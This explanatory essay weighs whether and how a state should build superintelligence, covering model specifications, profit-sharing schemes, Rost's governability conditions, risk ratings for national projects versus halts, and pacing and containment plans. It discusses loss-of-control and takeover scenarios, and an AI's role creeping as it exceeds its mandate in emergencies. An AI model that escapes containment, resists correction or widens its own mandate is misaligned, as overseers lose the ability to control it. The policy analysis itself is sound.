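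The respondents to these polls, all American, were not asked whether the government should build superintelligence. In the 2025 poll, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations to determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies close behind. In February, 66 percent agreed that decisions about AI's role in society need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". On this evidence, a president who started a project without Congress could not claim the public's backing.

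### Whose values would the system follow?

A specification is a document that sets out how a model should behave, including whose instructions it should prioritise and what it should refuse to do. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Developers use these documents to write training examples and grade a model's answers. Outsiders can use them to check whether a model's behaviour, such as refusing to criticise a minister, is a fault or something its developers intended.

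Company employees write these specifications, but in a state project, whoever ran the project would write them unless a law required otherwise. American agencies normally publish a draft rule and take public comments before adopting it, but the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions. Congress would have to require consultation explicitly, and could set the specification's outer limits itself.

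In the Intelsat design, limits on the AI's specification count as a major decision. Forethought's draft treaty gives the example that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. This is probably the most important limit in any specification for a joint project, because without it the other members would be paying for an American system.

A model may not follow its published specification, and other models may have different ones. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it. A government could similarly publish an admirable specification for its civilian system and keep a different one for its military system, so auditors would need to test both systems.

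The public could also help write the specification. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Their document overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. The model trained on it did about as well on language and math tests as one trained on Anthropic's document, and it showed less social bias. This is good evidence that engineers can turn public input into a working model, but the experiment covered only a chatbot whose rules the company remained free to change.

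Using the method worldwide would be politically harder. An assembly of 1,000 people, allocated in proportion to population, would have about 42 Americans and roughly 175 members each from India and China. The US government would be very unlikely to let such an assembly make binding decisions about a system it had mostly paid for, though it might accept one that gave advice and had a right to a published reply.

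Designing AI to refuse unlawful orders, already proposed as a safeguard against coups, would also partly answer the question of which values it should follow. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, whoever gives the order. Law has an advantage over a company's values because legislatures made it and courts can interpret it in public.

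But law permits a great deal that is cruel or unwise, and most laws assume human abilities, so no statute forbids a government from being irresistibly persuasive. Members of a joint project would also disagree about which laws to use. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. Law is therefore better suited to setting minimum standards than to deciding everything a superintelligence should value.

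### Who gains?

The best-known proposal for sharing the profits of AI is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. Long before earning profits equal to a noticeable share of world output, a company would sign a binding promise to give part of them away. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives away nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any profits above 10 percent.

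If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profits would give away $209 billion, about a tenth of its profits. The proposal's main attraction is that signing would cost a company almost nothing today, because no company earns close to that much. But the proposal is a contract for companies, so a government that owned the project would need a treaty or a statute instead, and it could repeal the statute.

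A public wealth fund that held AI shares for citizens might pay them little. Alaska's oil fund often pays residents more than $1,000 a year, but it has over $100,000 invested for each of them. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the 5 percent stake it reportedly discussed with the government would be worth about $147 per American, and a 4 percent payout would give each about $6 a year. The fund that Sanders proposes would own half of each company it covered. If those companies were worth $4 trillion in total, a 4 percent payout would give each American about $235 a year. Neither fund would pay anything to the 96 percent of humanity who are not American.

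Governments could share computing power instead of money. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a slice of an advanced model's capacity that they could use, sell or give away. If AI did most of the world's work, this would be like owning a worker. Each person's share would be very small at first. If a project with the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan divided a tenth of them equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about three seconds of one chip's time per day.

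### The equity reserve in the Intelsat design

Forethought's design reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it split equally between countries and half by population. If the project were worth $10 trillion and 190 countries with a combined 8 billion people qualified, each half would be worth $500 billion. Each country would then receive equity worth about $2.6 billion, plus about $62 per inhabitant.

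| Population | Equal share | Population share | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2.6 billion | $6 million | $2.6 billion | $26,400 |
| 5 million | $2.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $2.9 billion | $589 |
| 200 million | $2.6 billion | $12.5 billion | $15.1 billion | $76 |
| 1.4 billion | $2.6 billion | $87.5 billion | $90.1 billion | $64 |

The country of 5 million gets almost eight times as much per person as the country of 200 million. The equal split makes the offer attractive to small states, each of which can help enforce the ban on outside projects, but it is hard to defend as fair between people. These sums are the value of a stake, not cash. If the project paid out 5 percent of its value each year, the larger country would receive less than $4 per person, and its government might keep the money.

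The 52 percent American stake would be worth about $15,300 per American. Americans would have paid for their stake, while the reserve would be free to its recipients. But if the project had cost $1 trillion, Americans would have contributed only about $1,500 each.

The reserve looks much smaller as compensation for risk. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, a one in 1,000 chance of being killed is worth $13,000, and even at a tenth of the rate it is worth $1,300. The reserve comes to $76 for someone in the country of 200 million. Agencies meant the $13 million figure for small risks to scattered individuals, so it probably understates the harm of a danger to everyone at once. The draft treaty also promises countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", which could matter far more than the equity if the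 share were defined.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate that spending 5 percent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, depending on how output is measured. They think advanced AI could make that happen quickly. The shares in the table are modest mainly because $10 trillion is small compared with what superintelligence might produce.

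### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* gives five principles: democratization, empowerment, prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It describes democratization as "Resisting the potential for AI to consolidate power in the hands of the few" and prosperity as building a future where "everyone can have an excellent life". OpenAI attaches no sums or deadlines to these principles and gives nobody the right to enforce them. On the same page, it says it lobbies policymakers directly and engages with political action committees.

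In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. A government project might qualify, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

OpenAI has abandoned one specific promise to share its profits. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit instead received about a quarter of the company's shares. That stake may prove very valuable, but the company dropped the cap under ordinary competitive pressure, while courts and state attorneys general were watching.

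Anthropic's constitution comes closest to a commitment about power. It directs Claude to refuse to help any group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This constrains Claude to some extent, but Anthropic can rewrite the document and retrain the model.

### Would promises to share survive?

The main objection to all of these schemes is that nobody could enforce a promise against the holder of a decisive advantage, a problem that also weakens bargains between rival states. A court can make a company pay a windfall only while the state behind the court is stronger than the company. If the promise would be worthless when it matters most, other governments have little reason to give up their own projects in exchange for it.

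One reply is that sharing would become very cheap. Bostrom and colleagues argue that for an extremely rich state, the difference between giving 0.1 percent and giving nothing matters far more than the difference between 0.1 percent and 10 percent, so a little goodwill would be enough. But at their $40,000 standard, a state could support everyone on 0.1 percent of its output only if that output were about 3,000 times today's world economy. Until then, supporting everyone would take a larger share.

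The record of foreign aid suggests that rich states give, but less than they promise. In 1970 the United Nations set a target of 0.7 percent of national income, which most rich countries have never met. The United States gave about 0.2 percent in 2024 and closed its main aid agency the following year. This record supports the hope that states will give something, but it also shows how quickly a government can cut what it gives.

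A stronger reply is to give other countries things that the leader cannot easily take back. From the first year, before anyone had an overwhelming lead, they could receive their shares of chips, trained staff and income. They could also insist that the model be trained to follow the rule against loyalty to one country, and check this themselves. A government with superintelligence might still undo all of this, but it would have to seize property and retrain the system openly, which is harder than withholding a payment.

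The promise to share could also serve as insurance, since nobody yet knows who will get there first. Suppose that two states compete for a prize of 100 and that each values wealth by its square root, so that four times as much wealth is only twice as good. If their chances are equal, both would want the winner to hand over half. A state with a 60 percent chance of winning would want the winner to hand over about 31 percent, and one with a 90 percent chance would want about 1 percent. The favourite wants to share less as its lead grows, so governments that want a generous agreement need to reach it while the outcome is still in doubt.

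## Should it be built at all?

Safety rules, voting shares and promises to spread the wealth all depend on the state keeping control of the superintelligence it builds. Some opponents think no state could. Others think a state might, but that the chance of failure is too high to accept. Their proposals range from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research to a permanent ban.

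### Could a state stay sovereign over it?

Control would depend first on alignment. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether people could govern a superintelligence even if alignment were mostly solved. Rost imagines one that sincerely tries to do a limited official job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. In this scenario, human institutions could suspend or dissolve it and would have to renew its mandate regularly.

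Rost argues that theories of government take for granted "cognitive comparability", the idea that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind, so citizens can follow a minister's reasons or find someone who can. Theorists never needed to state this assumption because it had always been true.

He sets six conditions and treats each as necessary, so a proposal that misses even one is inadequate.

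| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict on a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | It has a right to govern, for example because citizens can assess its reasons | Fails, and only a new theory could help |
| Accountability | Overseers can see its reasoning, question it and punish failure | Fails for now, but better tools might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved technical problem |
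| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest its decisions | Fails, and only a new theory could help |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot, and its role does not creep | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government still works if the system fails | Fails, but better institutions might help |

An AI's reasoning might be unreadable because researchers lack the tools, which they may eventually build. Or it might be beyond human understanding even with every step visible. A determined citizen can get through a judge's 200-page opinion, but no amount of effort would help with reasoning that people cannot do. Limiting the AI to reasoning people can follow would lose much of what made it useful.

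Non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. A benevolent superintelligence that could overrule everyone would still dominate them.

Rost's most original point is that the checks would fail together. Even when a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and choose a successor. If three independent checks each missed 30 percent of serious mistakes, all three would miss the same mistake less than 3 percent of the time. But if every check depends on overseers understanding the same incomprehensible system, all three might miss the same 30 percent.

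A state could use its superintelligence only as an adviser, which Bostrom calls an oracle, and leave decisions to officials who answer to voters. In principle, that meets most of the conditions. But Rost describes how an AI's limited role grows. Legislators hand over another subject each time the AI does better than they did, or it exceeds its mandate in an emergency and everyone approves afterwards. An adviser's influence could grow in the same way. A president who always follows recommendations he cannot judge, because ignoring them keeps going badly, has only formal authority over the decision.

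The argument is weaker where people can check answers they could not have found. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that the proof has passed several important computer checks, and that Scientific American found independent mathematicians who think it almost certainly valid. A government could safely accept a proof on that basis, and perhaps a drug after clinical trials. It could not test a strategy for dealing with China that way, because it would never see what the alternative would have produced. Rost similarly suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge the results, and having several AIs check one another.

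Critics could object that Rost rigged the test, because democratic theory demands that citizens understand their rulers, and a ruler beyond understanding was bound to fail. Rost answers that the same conditions give mixed results for human institutions, since central banks largely meet the accountability condition while emergency powers strain corrigibility. That reply won't persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, but such a person still needs an independent way to tell whether the outcomes are good, and the superintelligence might be the only one able to judge whether the measurements mean anything.

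The result therefore depends on the size of the gap. Overseeing a system slightly better than the best experts might resemble overseeing a central bank, but there is no political precedent for overseeing one that is 1,000 times more capable. This reasoning is behind a suggestion that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made on 30 November. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes them as favouring "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".

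### Four courses and their risks

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a national project with three other courses and rates each for its risk of four kinds of catastrophe. Barnett and Scher both work on technical governance at MIRI.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
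| US national project: the government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: companies continue much as they do now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage: rivals hold each other back by force | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, based on the view that near-term superintelligence would escape control by default. A reader who thinks alignment is easy would lower the "high" ratings for loss of control. The national project would still look bad on war and tyranny, since a superintelligence could be more useful to a would-be dictator if it obeyed orders.

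They also list seven ways in which a national project could fail, roughly in the order they would arise:

1. The United States does not have a big enough lead, and China overtakes it.
2. Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The project provokes a war, or sabotage that escalates.
4. Chips or methods run out before the AI is good enough.
5. The AI has the wrong goals, either because alignment is too hard or because the project rushed.
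6. Superintelligence does not bring a decisive advantage, for instance because it cannot stop a nuclear counter-attack.
7. Politics fails, through a power grab or because officials are too afraid of one to use the system.

If a project had an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the seven dangers, and the chances were independent, it would get past all of them about 21 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, it would succeed a little under half the time. The dangers are linked, so the odds could be better. Some failures would also be much worse than others. If progress stalled for lack of chips, taxpayers would lose money, while a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone.

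Barnett and Scher favour a halt, though they admit that it would be difficult, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. They would lift it only when researchers had justified confidence that development would not cause a catastrophe, which might take decades. For now they mainly want governments to build an off switch, meaning the laws, inspections and chip controls that a halt would need. People who reject a halt today could still support these measures, since they would also help against terrorists. But the measures would put every advanced chip under government supervision, which is why Barnett and Scher rate the danger of lock-in as medium.

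Although they oppose a national project, they think it might make a later halt easier, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate. A project that found its own work too dangerous could also switch to designing the technology that enforces a halt. This is an advantage over 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work separately while their competitors continued. One order could stop the project, but its leaders might be unwilling to give it, and it would not bind China. Congress could reduce the first problem by writing the conditions for stopping into the law that created the project.

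### A ban and a treaty to enforce it

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely. Rost counts more than 133,000 signatories. The statement is short and does not specify how to enforce the prohibition.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while people keep today's safe applications. Because the two countries don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance. Chips are easier to track than research because they are bulky and come from a handful of factories. Better algorithms would also steadily weaken the limits,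 as they would weaken MAGIC's limits.

In the United States, the Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, and create a Cabinet-level department for AI. It would bind only developers under American law, so stopping other developers would require a treaty.

Pressure on Congress grew after Alexandr Wang's warning on 22 November about losing control. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he also criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safely. Wang did not propose a law or say that Meta would slow down. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, reacted by calling for an immediate end to training new frontier models and for a deal with China. Representative Yassamin Ansari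 said that Congress could not wait until 2027. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency.

Congress is far from passing a ban. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some members also want a "kill switch". Lawmakers have not agreed whether federal rules should override state laws. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow development. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The nuclear campaign never won a freeze, though within a few years the superpowers signed treaties to reduce their arsenals.

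### Slowing down

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI down without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that the ability to prevent harm needs time to catch up with the technology, which had been advancing extremely fast since the summer. Besides the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, he called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate.

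On 30 November Amodei became more specific. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, so that people have time to study each model before it helps build the next. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

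Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that once full self-improvement began, AI would take six more generations to become as capable as he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days. The legal minimum Amodei wants would add 12 to 18 months, which is enough time to run serious experiments but probably not to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years.

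thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the belief underneath the plan. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the central claim is that AI's dangers depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, so that good choices can make the risks very small. The blogger agrees that careless developers make things worse, but says Amodei asserts that care will be enough without arguing for it. That is fair as far as it goes. Careful engineering made airliners safe because engineers could study crashes, and nobody might be left to study a lost superintelligence.

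Others think the speed limit goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. Exempting small developers would help with that. The problem of aligning officials would be worse in a state project, because officials who own a model have more power to abuse than officials who can only delay it.

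### Plan A

The most detailed plan for building superintelligence slowly is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay it from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course as the "least bad plan" it knows of, but does not predict it. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* gives the release date as 9 July 2026 and lists four companions to Plan A: B, C, D and S.

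Plan A assumes that the two governments will cheat if they can. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how they would prevent it:

1. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, through the few companies that design and make them.
2. They would find the existing chips, using sales records and the size of large data centres. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of them.
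3. They would move all these chips to "whitesites", data centres that each side could inspect.

Private companies would keep training and selling models at the whitesites, below a capability limit that both countries would raise together. Capabilities would stop rising in the mid-2030s, at the level of the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of AIs at that level would then work on alignment while confined to the data centres. Guards would search visitors for storage devices, network links would be too slow to copy a model out, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for trouble. These precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so nobody would build one yet.

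If the research succeeded, governments would give aligned AIs the "sovereignty layer" of the state, including control of nuclear weapons, around 2040. Human leaders would keep making policy, but an AI would refuse to help with a coup or to launch missiles without reason. The two governments would deliberately give up their final say. The result would be closer to Bostrom's sovereign, an AI with its own broad mandate, than to a superintelligence that a state directs.

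The planners do not want the delay to last much longer than a decade or two. Arms agreements weaken over time. For example, the last Russian-American limit on long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Better chips and methods would eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model. A government might also hide 1.5 percent of its chips, and the planners think those chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

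That last estimate depends heavily on the pace of research. The hidden chips would be about one sixty-seventh of the total. By a rough calculation, if better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, in about six years the hidden project could match what all the country's chips could do at the start. The planners can therefore count on a safe decade only if secret researchers improve their methods more slowly than that, or if an intelligence explosion needs far more than today's compute.

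The scenario's politics are less convincing than its engineering. It assumes that American leaders make only good choices, as the Astral Codex Ten writer admits, so it cannot show how a country would come to make them. A reader commenting on the announcement also doubted that a government alarmed enough to sign such a treaty would leave the technology with private companies. Seizing the companies would be a simpler promise to make to voters.

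### The case for going on

The strongest reason to build superintelligence is that it might help people who are alive now. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would result in 300 million deaths, a little under 4 percent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. By his estimate, the delay would have to remove between a fifth and two-fifths of the risk. If future generations also count, a much smaller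 reduction would be enough.

The harm from delay also depends on what weaker systems can do. If the confined AIs in Plan A cured cancer in the 2030s, most of the 300 million would not be lost. But the scenario is very optimistic about these systems, with each citizen's dividend growing from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, doubling every four months. The case for patience should not rest on such numbers.

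Supporters of building also fear that others would not stop. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it halted alone for more than a year. Even inside the United States, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November while Anthropic was preparing to slow down. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a large model that anyone can download and no treaty could recall. Critics reply that China fears extinction too, and that giving up on an agreement without trying to reach one guarantees a race. If China mostly copies the leaders, an American halt would also slow China for a while.

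Some people doubt that there is anything to ban. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is authoritarian people using the technology. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers whose median estimate for when AI would match people at a broad range of work was 2047, though the survey predates the advances of 2026. If the doubters are right, a ban would do very little harm and a trillion-dollar state project would be a waste. Their view is a better argument against the project than against the ban, but it does count against permanent surveillance of every chip.

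The Trump administration bases its case on competition and growth. AP reports that the president considers AI critical to America's position in the world and a driver of the stock market, and that he encourages companies to police themselves. In March the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. AP's list of those requests did not include addressing loss of control of AI.

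Mark Zuckerberg's position is harder to classify. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September he implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had held back its own model. According to Wang, he also wants every laboratory to use the vast majority of its compute to serve customers rather than improve AI. That could slow self-improvement, but it would not cap the total compute used for research. If "vast majority" meant 90 percent, a company with a million chips would still have 100,000 for research, and could double that by doubling its data centres.

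### What each side would have to show

Supporters of a state project would have to show that people can oversee work they could not do themselves. They could start now by planting faults in the output of today's strongest models and measuring how often human overseers, with AI help, catch them. Rost's argument would be much weaker if the catch rate held up as the models improved. If it fell with each generation, the government would be building a system it could not direct. Supporters would also need evidence that the American lead is long enough to leave time for safety work, and a law that would make the project's leaders stop.

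Supporters of a ban have to show that inspectors could enforce it for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe. The two governments could test this before signing anything by having one team hide chips and another look for them. Even if the searchers found 98.5 percent of the chips, the ban would fail if the rest were enough to build superintelligence. Supporters also need to explain how the ban would end, because "until it is safe" could mean never, and the officials who enforced the ban would gain power from keeping it.

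Amodei's waiting periods are the easiest proposal to judge because Anthropic has already begun using them. The company could publish what its staff learned about each model in the first 14 days and what they learned only later. If serious faults usually turned up in the third month, two weeks would be too short, and even 60 days might be.

People who expect AI progress to stall need the least from governments, because events will show whether they are right. They would be right if AI systems did a growing share of AI research and new models still arrived no faster.
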